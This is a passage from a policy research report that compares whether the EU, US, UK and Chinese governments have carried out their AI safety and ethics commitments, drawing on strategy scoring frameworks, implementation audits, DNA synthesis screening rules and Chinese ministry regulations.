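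An older study by Foffano and colleagues examined whether national AI strategies funded their ethics commitments. In the summer of 2020, when 23 of the 27 EU members had strategies, they selected the 15 that were official and available in English. Two researchers separately labelled every passage that put a figure on current or future national investment, and found at least one such passage in 11 strategies. Five countries (Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, Malta and Spain) planned an ethics committee to supervise AI, and Malta also proposed a certification scheme. None of the five gave details of the resources for these plans, though Denmark allocated 1.5 billion kroner to cyber and information security. The closest any strategy came to funding ethics was a €2.3 million Dutch research call for explainable, socially aware and responsible AI.

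Foffano and colleagues acknowledge that some governments may have left budget figures out of their strategies. An ethics committee also costs little compared with a supercomputer, and a ministry can run one from its ordinary budget. The study therefore shows that ethics was the less developed part of these plans in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, but it cannot show whether the committees ever met.

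### Scoring everything a government has issued

A government may put its economic goals in a strategy and its safety duties in a law, so comparing strategies alone can be unfair. The framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 for seven countries and the EU avoids this by scoring a whole portfolio: every official instrument that a government had adopted by a fixed date. It has 25 criteria in five categories, which cover risk and safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic benefit. Each criterion has several parts, and evaluators give each part a score from 1 to 5, citing the provision that supports it:

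- 1: a search of the listed documents finds nothing relevant.
- 2: the government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment and names no responsible body.
- 3: there is a concrete provision with important details missing.
- 4: the provisions are clear and show how the commitment works.
- 5: the provisions also specify the responsible body, procedure and scope in detail.

By these definitions, the Commission's 2018 aim would probably receive a 2 and Belgium's investment plan a 3.

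Evaluators can also mark an item "not scorable" if they cannot tell whether a provision exists. Suppose a criterion has three equally weighted parts. Two score 4 and 2, and the documents needed to score the third are unavailable. The criterion then scores 3, the average of the two known scores. Treating the missing part as absent would give 2.3 and penalise the government for publishing less. This rule matters most for China, and it is similar to distinguishing a dropped commitment from one that cannot be verified.

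The five categories have equal weight but contain different numbers of criteria, so each of the four criteria on rights is worth 5% of the total, and each of the six on feasibility about 3.3%. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to look at the categories before the total, because the total could hide weak safety rules behind strong innovation policy.

The framework has not yet been used to score a complete portfolio, so there are no results for China, the United States, the EU or Britain. The only example concerns legal force, for which the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2. The framework covers what governments provide "on paper" and "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes", so a well-drafted law that nobody enforces could score highly.

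Zhang and colleagues produced scores, but only for China. They built an index of 43 yes-or-no questions and applied it in detail to five of their 54 policies. They concluded that China's policies were generally well structured but weak on long-term planning, incentives and coordination between levels of government. Weak coordination is what one would expect from Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account of bargaining ministries. A policy can earn a "yes" on the index for describing coordination even if that coordination never takes place.

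### Comparisons that rely on judgement

Some scholars compare strategies without scoring them. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) examines what the EU and the US said they wanted from AI and how far each had got. It finds the EU's vision more coherent, but gives two reasons to doubt that the draft AI Act would deliver it: most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, and the meaning of value-laden requirements would depend on standards bodies that outside interest groups find hard to join. It describes US federal efforts on safe and trustworthy AI as "limited" and consisting mostly of guidance, while cities such as San Francisco and Portland introduced their own restrictions on facial recognition.

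US documents were inconsistent about what "American values" were. The Trump administration's AI website included privacy among them, but the 2019 executive order listed it separately. A word count would not show this inconsistency because it would record both as support for privacy.

The weakness of this approach is that the verdict depends partly on the reader's values. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the two visions by their own ethical views and that several visions could be valid. Their assessment is also dated, since it came before the final AI Act and Biden's main executive order on AI. According to *Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies*, a later comparison of China and the US by Hine and Floridi traces the two countries' AI policies to differences in philosophy and political system. If they are right, the same words in the two countries'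 strategies may commit them to different things.

### Where the wording misleads

Counting words or themes tends to give texts credit for rhetoric. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) hand-coded six international documents and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The AI Act, a law backed by fines, contained 59 of the concepts, only slightly more than the 51 in the EU expert group's voluntary ethics guidelines. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compared 14 leading countries, including China, the US and Britain, and found that all of them emphasised responsible AI for the public good. Zhang and colleagues used word frequencies only to help choose their questions and based the scores on their own reading.

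Translation can affect China's results in particular. Faveri and Bhasin do not list China's strategy among those in other languages, so they presumably coded an English translation. Their scheme has separate codes for national security and for safe and secure AI, so a translator's choice of English word for *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", may determine which code a Chinese sentence receives. Azin and Zandhessami found that national security was especially prominent in strategies from the US, China and "aligned nations", but translators' word choices may explain some of that prominence in China's case. Prabhakar and colleagues ask evaluators to work from the original language or a documented translation. Coding ambiguous passages both ways and reporting the range would show how much the results depend on this word.

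Changes in wording need similarly careful interpretation. The American and British testing institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but this does not by itself show that they stopped any tests. Existing rules can also cover new risks. A government that never mentions AI agents, for instance, may still regulate them through general duties on human oversight or cybersecurity.

Zhu collected companion documents because a commitment missing from a revised policy may have moved to another document. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but it did not connect the two in its account of the revision. Anyone who compared only the old and new policies would have coded those commitments as removed. Governments can move commitments in the same way, so a coder has to search beyond the strategy before recording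 one as dropped.

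## Audits that count completed commitments

An implementation audit checks how many of a government's promises officials have carried out. The United States has the most examples because its executive orders mostly give named agencies instructions that outsiders can list and follow up. Audits show more about what governments do than comparisons of strategy texts do, but most auditors still accept a published document as proof that an agency has acted.

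### Three early American mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, by the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho, audited two of Trump's first-term executive orders, 13859 and 13960, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. All three had the force of law. The researchers split them into separate requirements for government action and looked for public evidence that each had been met. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, by Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), gives the number of requirements as 45. Some had a fixed deadline, some called for regular or continuous action, and others were open-ended. The researchers also searched more than 200 federal agencies for two documents: a plan identifying the agency's powers to regulate AI, and an inventory of the AI systems it used.

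Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) found that fewer than 40% of the requirements passed, or at most 17. Of the agencies examined, 88% had not provided the plan, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grants, describes the inventory finding differently, saying that nearly half of agencies left out machine-learning systems that outsiders already knew about.

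The Stanford team blamed a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity, including too little training and money. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on assuming that work with no public record was not done. That assumption is fairly safe for the inventories but weaker for internal tasks, which a department may have finished without posting anything online. The audit also cannot rule out a political explanation. Trump signed order 13960 in December 2020, weeks before he left office, so agencies had to carry out most of it under his successor.

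### Deadlines and named owners

Stanford began tracking Executive Order 14110 within weeks of Biden signing it in October 2023. For each of the order's 150 requirements, the tracker listed the responsible body, any supporting bodies, the type of task and the deadline. More than 50 federal bodies were responsible for leading at least one requirement. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) reports that 72% of the requirements had a fixed date, nearly always within a year. The safety section had the highest share of requirements with fixed dates, at 90%, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% for privacy and for workers.

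The AI executive order set 21 requirements due within 90 days, and the White House announced that agencies had completed all of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) could confirm that 11 were complete and eight were in progress, but could not confirm the other two. Stanford counted a requirement as complete only if there was sufficient public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. The National Science Foundation's pilot of a shared computing resource for researchers met this standard because it had a website and its partners had made announcements about it. Stanford marked a State Department requirement as in progress because the department had started a trial of visa renewals inside the country, but the order also called for a continuing supply of visa appointments for AI experts. According to the fact sheet, the Transportation Department had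 set up a working group, but Stanford found no other evidence of it.

Security work is harder to confirm from public records. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and Stanford accepted that publishing them could endanger national security. Even a list of the agencies that had missed the deadline might have helped an attacker choose a target. Audits may therefore underrate some safety commitments because officials have good reasons to keep the results private.

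Stanford credited the improvement since 2022 to clearer tasks, assigned responsibilities, deadlines and reporting duties, and to pressure from Congress and the press. In its earlier data, requirements with deadlines did have a considerably higher verified completion rate than those without, but the deadlines may not have caused all of the difference. Officials tend to set deadlines for tasks with a definite product, and many of the early actions under Order 14110 were easy, such as setting up two task forces and issuing seven requests for information or comments. Tasks without deadlines are often to "consider" or "prioritize" something, and an outsider can hardly tell when an agency has finished doing so. Stanford last updated the status column in June 2024 and closed the tracker after Trump revoked the order, so it never produced a final score for all 150 requirements.

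The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can question officials and read internal papers. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it selected from the order. Nine months earlier it had reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found comprehensive information in only five. Agencies did much better when the GAO checked whether they had set up posts and councils than when it checked the quality of what they had produced.

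The same thing happened in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), which the Administrative Conference of the United States commissioned, according to FedScoop. By October 2024, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a plan for complying with the White House's rules on AI or a statement that they used none. Under the 2019 order only 12% of the agencies covered had published a plan, although that order covered a different group. The researchers then read the 42 compliance plans that agencies of all sizes had filed:

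| What the plan contained | Plans, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| An internal body to govern AI | 37 |
| Barriers to responsible use, such as money or staff | 28 |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 |
| A statement that the agency was setting up safeguards and oversight | 14 |
| An explanation of how the safeguards worked | 9 |

Clear deadlines and named owners seem to have led agencies to write the plans, but they had less effect on what the plans contained. Money was also short. About 65% of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets, though the researchers note that uncertainty about the budget may have contributed. Among publicly named chief AI officers, 89% already held another senior post. An official who is also the chief information officer may have little time to design safeguards.

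### The AI Action Plan after one year

CSET (2025) made a tracker of the main provisions in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, listing who is responsible for each, who supports them and what kind of action they should take. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked progress on all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify the remaining 33 from public records.

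The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, broadly approves of the plan and calls the progress significant. It also makes clear that "complete" means the administration has issued a public administrative output. It found the best evidence of progress on recommendations that an agency can fulfil by publishing a document or launching a programme. It found less evidence where success required building something, getting money from Congress or winning the consent of companies and other countries. For example, the General Services Administration has set up several ways for agencies to buy AI systems, but the GAO found that four agencies, including that one, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

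The published totals do not separate safety from the plan's much larger economic agenda. Five recommendations directly concern the safety or security of AI. The rough grades below are based on the Wilson Center's evidence, but the Wilson Center did not assign them.

| Recommendation | Evidence at 27 August 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models for national security risks | CAISI had published several evaluations | Operationalized |
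| Write standards for secure AI data centres | NIST had issued an initial draft | In progress |
| Fund research on interpretable and controllable AI | The audit's report does not discuss it | Unverifiable |
| Enforce screening of synthetic DNA orders | No new government-wide rule | Unverifiable |
| Help DNA suppliers share information on suspicious customers | No such mechanism found | Unverifiable |

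Two of the five items had visible results, compared with 70 of the 103 recommendations overall. Five items are too few for a reliable comparison, and another reader might add or remove some. Even model testing, the strongest of the five, had an unclear effect because the public record did not show whether agencies used CAISI's findings when they bought software or protected infrastructure.

### DNA screening from 2023 to 2026

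Screening of synthetic DNA has by far the longest documented history of these five. Federal guidance on it dates from 2010 and was still voluntary when revised in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Order 14110 then made the guidance a condition of federal research money. The White House science office, OSTP, set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released on 29 April. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers who declared that they screened their orders. The main weakness was that the system relied on the suppliers' own declarations.

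Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 but did not abandon screening. His order of 5 May 2025 on biological research gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. In July, his Action Plan also called for real enforcement and a way to share information about suspicious customers. The 90-day deadline passed in early August without a new framework.

For the next 15 months, experts disagreed about whether the old rule still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the May order as countermanding the funding requirements. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the order did not explicitly rescind them, and the Wilson Center treated them as still in force. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask the science office whether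 a new framework existed. Legis1 reports that a month later the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether one did. The Wilson Center's audit in August found neither the enforcement nor the information-sharing, although it acknowledged that some of the work might not be public.

Ten weeks after the audit's cutoff date, on 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains the main change: NIST will set standards for the software and services that screen orders and check them against those standards, so suppliers' own declarations will count for less. A supplier must then do the following to get onto a public list of approved sellers:

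- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) through a screener that NIST has verified
- check who the customer is
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep its screening records for at least eight years

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the rules and penalties in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Grant recipients who buy elsewhere can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

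The policy still has large gaps. It does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who pay with private money, and NTI doubts that suppliers with only private customers will accept the cost voluntarily. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays criticisms that American scientists made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, while laboratories already have many older ones, and that people can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

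By December 2026 this commitment counts as operationalized, though late. NIST and the health department have duties and dates, and the rule is public. Someone who counts screened orders instead of rules would call the commitment postponed, because the requirements do not fully take effect until October 2027. The Action Plan's request for information-sharing may still be unmet, since reporting a customer to the FBI does not warn other suppliers.

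The change of president probably interrupted the commitment, because the new administration chose to rewrite a framework that was barely a year old. It did not end the commitment, which both presidents wanted. Vague wording and industry opposition are poor explanations for the delay, because the commitment was specific and major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation that would go further and cover the whole domestic market. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Without a statute, a later president could revise the policy again.

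### Official auditors and self-assessment

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, published Special Report 08/2024 on the EU's AI ambitions in May 2024. Its auditors examined whether the Commission had issued its plans and whether those plans had worked. They found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private investment alongside it, and that it lacked the tools to coordinate its efforts with those of member states. The EU's investment targets had not changed since 2018, and the gap between American and European investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. An audit that only confirmed that the Commission had published its coordinated plans would have reached a much more favourable conclusion. However, the report is mostly about investment and came out before the AI Act took effect, so it cannot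 show whether the Act's rules for high-risk systems protect anyone.

The UK government assesses its own progress on Matt Clifford's plan. In January 2026 it announced that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". The prime minister's data science team built a public dashboard showing the status of each action, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* The count covers what the government promised, which was sometimes less than Clifford recommended. For instance, ministers could meet their commitment on regulators' annual reports without requiring all regulators to publish one.

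The progress report has no separate total for safety, but three of the actions it describes concern safety fairly directly:

- **The AI Security Institute** received £240 million, employed more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. This is a substantial result. The report does not mention the promise to put the institute on a statutory footing.
- **AI assurance**, meaning independent checks on AI products, had a roadmap, a new measurement centre and an £11 million fund. The fund was not yet open for applications.
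- **Regulators' reports** were still to come. Regulators would publish plans for enabling safe innovation and then begin to report each year.

Only the institute had clearly moved beyond preparation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calculated that the government had met just half of the recommendations on regulation. Those recommendations include proposals to loosen copyright rules for AI training and to let firms try out products that current regulation hinders, so this figure doesn't measure only safety either.

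Lewis Silkin also noted that the 50 actions did not include stronger AI legislation. Delays to Labour's promised binding rules for the most powerful models therefore could not lower the number of actions counted as complete.

Britain's 2021 strategy has had less systematic scrutiny. In March 2024 the National Audit Office published a survey in which 37% of 87 public bodies said they had deployed AI, but it did not assess the strategy's commitments individually.

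China appears to have no public equivalent of the Stanford or Wilson Center audits. If ministries carried out the assessments that the 2017 plan required, they do not seem to have published results for each task. China's National Audit Office publishes reports, but mainly on public spending. Outsiders therefore have to judge the Chinese commitments from individual rules, standards and enforcement notices, with no overall completion rate to compare with the American or British ones.

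### One record, several scores

The same record can produce very different percentages, depending on what the auditor counts and who the auditor is.

| Record | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, requirements due in 90 days | 100% complete (White House); 90% complete or in progress (Stanford) | 52% complete (Stanford) |
| US agencies' AI plans in 2024 | 86% of the largest agencies filed a plan or a statement | 21% of all plans explained how safeguards worked |
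| US AI Action Plan after one year | 68% complete, partly implemented or in progress | 7% complete |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan after one year | 76% of all actions met (government) | About half of the regulation items met (Lewis Silkin) |

All these figures count requirements equally, regardless of importance. Setting up a task force counts as much as making every federally funded laboratory buy screened DNA. Governments can also influence the completion rate when they draft the list, since ten small, easy tasks will raise it more than one difficult reform.

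Gaikwad and colleagues propose judging a policy by what it allows an affected person to do. They ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct a mistake. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and coded 49 governance documents from 19 American states. One North Carolina document tells state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also says it creates no enforceable right. An auditor who counts published duties would record the promise of notice as kept, even though a resident who never received notice could not use the document to demand it.

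Whether DNA screening works may eventually be tested more directly. Under the November policy, NIST is supposed to probe screeners and suppliers for weaknesses. It could do this by placing test orders for dangerous sequences and seeing whether anyone fills them. The policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding".

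## China's ministry and provincial plans

China publishes no audit of its AI commitments, so outsiders have to trace clauses from its strategies through later documents. This works for two of the three Chinese test cases. The first is the 2017 plan's promise of laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025. Ministries have turned much of that promise into binding rules, although there is still no AI law. The second is the Communist Party's 2024 promise of a system for overseeing AI safety. That promise has mostly led to further documents that repeat it.

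### From ethical principles to ethics committees

The industry ministry acted first, issuing its programme for 2018 to 2020 in December 2017, five months after the State Council's plan. The programme set precise targets for products, such as an average accuracy of 96% for Chinese speech recognition. The ministry also wanted a framework for controlling AI security risks by 2020, and a platform for testing products, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It set no comparable figures for these, so outsiders would have found it much harder to show that officials had fallen short on security than on speech recognition.

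The science ministry dealt with ethics and was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, a period the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era" because the government concentrated on rapid development. In June 2019 an expert committee under the ministry published eight principles, including fairness, privacy and controllability. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms with 18 more specific instructions for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms provided the ethical code for designers that the 2017 plan had called for, but they contained no penalties.

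Ethics review became mandatory for ethically sensitive AI work in December 2023, when the science ministry's review rules for all fields of research took effect. Organisations doing such work had to set up a review committee, and a short list of projects also needed a second review by outside experts. The list included algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk.

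On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued separate measures for AI. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by Beijing-based Concordia AI, compares them with the earlier draft. Universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they begin. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final measures omit that phrase. An organisation may pay an outside service centre to do the review, but that centre cannot also do the second review of a high-risk project.

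The promise therefore became stronger over seven years, unlike most of the commitments examined so far. It is less clear how much the committees will do. When the measures came out, two state-backed institutes were still planning the standards for assessing ethical risks and training reviewers. A company that appoints its own committee may also prefer members who tend to approve projects. The number of projects the committees stop or change would be a good measure of their effect.

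### The internet regulator's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration wrote the rules that companies probably notice most. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and those on generative AI in August 2023. The deepfake rules, which cover a subject the 2017 plan barely anticipated, require providers to label synthetic media that could mislead the public and to tell users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

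The later documents meet some clauses of the 2017 plan much better than others.

| The 2017 plan called for | What followed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An ethical code for AI designers | Principles in 2019, norms in 2021, review rules in 2023 and 2026 | The code is an exhortation; the reviews are a duty |
| Open supervision of algorithms | 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | Duty to inform users and let them switch recommendations off |
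| The ability to assess and control AI security | 2023 rules on generative AI | Duty to pass an assessment before offering many public services |
| Safety rules for self-driving cars | A bill revising the Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft |
| Research on civil and criminal liability for AI | Proposals by legal scholars | No dedicated law |

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a developer of generative AI tests its model against a bank of questions and gives the regulator access before launch, and both the provincial and the national office must approve. Concordia AI compares this assessment to a licensing regime. It is stricter than anything the American or British government requires of chatbots before release. But the tests mostly cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so China has kept this promise mainly in the older Chinese sense of *anquan*.

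Regulators have since written narrower rules for particular uses. In 2025, for instance, they required any organisation that stores facial information on more than 100,000 people to register with its local cyberspace office, as Chambers reports.

Whether China met its 2025 deadline depends on what counts as a law. The legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules, which rank below both. The Cyberspace Administration's three main AI rules are all departmental rules. The highest fine in the algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, although regulators can also suspend parts of a service. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng recommends moving algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation to give them more authority.

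China had its "initial" body of AI rules about two years early if departmental rules count, but much less if only laws do. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 includes duties on automated decisions, such as a ban on unreasonable price differences, but it is a privacy law that covers AI only in part. The State Council's wording allows either reading, which makes it easier for officials to report success.

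### One rule before and after consultation

Drafts are one of the few ways outsiders can see how a Chinese safety rule changes. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China compared the two texts article by article.

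| | Draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All "human-like" AI | Only services with continuous emotional interaction; tutoring bots and productivity tools are exempt |
| A user who seems suicidal | A human takes over the conversation | The provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Settings for children | One mode for all minors | Different modes by age, with parental consent for those under 14 |
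| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Complete ban |

The agencies also renamed the "service regulation" chapter "service promotion and regulation" and added childcare to the uses they encourage.

The requirement to have a human take over would have been the most expensive, because a popular service would need trained staff at all hours. By the definitions used here, the agencies diluted this duty. Companies still have an obligation under the final wording, but they can meet it in several ways, and an inspector will find it harder to prove that a company failed. The agencies strengthened child protection. The ban on virtual partners for minors is also easier to check than a duty to intervene appropriately, at least if the service knows its users' ages.

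The pattern fits organised opposition, since the duties that would have burdened industry most became weaker, but it could equally reflect a regulator realising that its draft was impractical. The companies' comments would help to separate the two explanations, but without them the drafts show only what changed. The generative AI rules had softened similarly in 2023, when a requirement that output be true and accurate became a duty to take measures to improve accuracy. But the final ethics review measures, which came out eight days before the companion rule, were firmer than their draft.

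### The general AI law

The 2017 plan promised AI laws but did not specify one overall AI statute. The State Council first included one in its 2023 annual legislative plan, which listed a draft AI Law for submission to the legislature. The wording has changed several times since.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | A draft "AI Law" is in preparation |
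| May 2025 | State Council plan | "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation", but no AI law among the listed drafts |
| May 2026 | Legislature's plan | Research and drafting, with review as circumstances allow |
| November 2026 | State planning commission | Faster "basic and comprehensive" legislation |

The lists of bills in the legislative plans show more about priorities than the prefaces do. The State Council's plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 draft laws to submit that year, including revisions of the water and teachers laws, and a further group in preparation. Neither group includes AI. The legislature's plan, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), schedules 34 bills for review and puts AI in a third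 category, alongside projects on farming support and online abuse.

The law may have stalled. AI Safety in China (2025) describes the 2025 wording as what appeared to be a step back from the two previous years. In April 2026 state media published two articles arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. Legal scholars have written several drafts. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, while a group at Nanjing University prefers a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later rules.

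The other reading is that the government replaced one large law with a series of smaller changes. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of another of the scholars' drafts, argued in two newspaper essays in 2025 that the approach was evolving. She wrote that legislators would first add AI provisions to laws they were already revising and pass small, targeted regulations, and turn to comprehensive legislation later. A justice vice-minister described the same preference for small and fast lawmaking at a press conference in May 2026 (Ji 2026, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*).

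In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the article, the state will support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It sits in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new binding duties for developers, as AI Safety in China points out. It is a very weak substitute for an AI law, though it may give ministries a firmer legal basis for later rules.

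The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is much better evidence. The bill, as described in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (Zhang and Peng, 2026), requires a self-driving car to pass a test of whether it follows the rules of the road, and its owner to register it, before it goes into traffic. It makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for the car's traffic violations and bars them from exaggerating what the automated driving can do. The 2017 plan asked for specific duties of this kind. The legislature began its review of the bill in August 2026, nine years after the plan. A traffic law does not, however, cover software that screens job applicants or recommends medical treatment.

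Officials became more enthusiastic about a general AI law during 2026, at least in public. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission said the government would speed up the legislation and build the main framework of an AI legal system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later, the legislature passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified an agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures passed.

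The general AI law is best described as postponed, though it could also return in a weaker form. The State Council has never withdrawn it, and "comprehensive legislation" could still mean a single statute. Xi Jinping has been in charge throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain the delay. A shortage of legislative time may explain some of it, but the government found time for 34 other bills. Doubt about whether to have such a law seems a more likely reason. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how people use it and how the existing rules work. AI is changing so quickly that this condition could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

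### The promised supervision system

The Third Plenum promised AI safety oversight in a single sentence. The accompanying study guide for party members warned against sacrificing safety for development. Early in 2025, Concordia AI was certain that the government would implement the promise but did not know how. The government might pass a law, create a new institution or only issue more standards.

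In May 2025 the government's first white paper on national security repeated the call for safety oversight and evaluation. That September, the standards committee TC260 turned part of that call into guidelines for AI emergencies. The guidelines divide incidents into four levels of severity, with large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security at the top and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. They advise companies to form response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators. This advice is practical, and an inspector could check whether companies follow it. But the guidelines deal mostly with content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and they do not cover systems that escape their operators' control.

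The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 repeats many phrases from the August 2025 "AI Plus" initiative almost word for word. It sets priorities for 2026 to 2030 and affects budgets and officials' incentives, so a safety clause there should matter more than one in a white paper. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. In the plan, the government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments and to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

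At the same session, the head of the planning commission cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. There is no comparable figure for safety, so if local officials still respond to measurable targets as O'Brien and Li described, they have more reason to pursue output, which their superiors can check.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* disagreed about the speech's importance. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that it was Xi's first known reference specifically to losing control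 of AI, but doubted that Chinese leaders meant the same thing by this as Western safety researchers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a shift in attitude but left open whether action would follow.

Four and a half months later, the evidence is mixed. On 31 July a spokesman for the planning commission promised monitoring, early warning and emergency response in nearly the same words as Xi. The headline of ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) says that work on an "AI Law" will speed up, but the remarks quoted in the article are about risk monitoring and jobs. Concordia AI's later briefings list a warning from the AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, a third version of TC260's safety framework and new export controls on AI. The legislature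 also amended the Emergency Response Law in November, though Xinhua's report does not link the change to AI.

None of this amounts to the new system that the Third Plenum promised. The Cyberspace Administration has real powers to supervise chatbots, but it had them a year before the Plenum. No public document identifies a supervisor with the power to stop the release of systems with the most dangerous capabilities. The commitment cannot yet be verified, but it is too early to call it dropped because the Plenum's reforms are not due until 2029.

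Another reason public documents are a poor guide here is that they leave out some of what the leadership does. Sheehan noted that the leadership never announced the planning commission's coordinating role, and Arcesati points out that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came in closed Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. A supervision system could therefore be further along than it looks. The published record can also make progress look greater than it is. The phrase "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" now appears in the Five-Year Plan, Xi's speech, a press conference and a scholars' draft law. This shows that the phrase has spread, but treating each appearance as a step towards implementation would count the same promise several times.

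### Provinces and cities

No full count of local AI plans with safety clauses appears to exist. The nearest figure comes from Concordia AI's work for its report series, *State of AI Safety in China*. In 2024 it had found that six of the mainland's 31 provincial-level governments had policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, including the three main AI centres, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the report, describes these policies as mainly promoting development, with some provisions on safety testing and ethics. Shanghai and Beijing also set up AI safety laboratories that year, although by early 2025 Concordia AI had seen no further news of the Shanghai laboratory.

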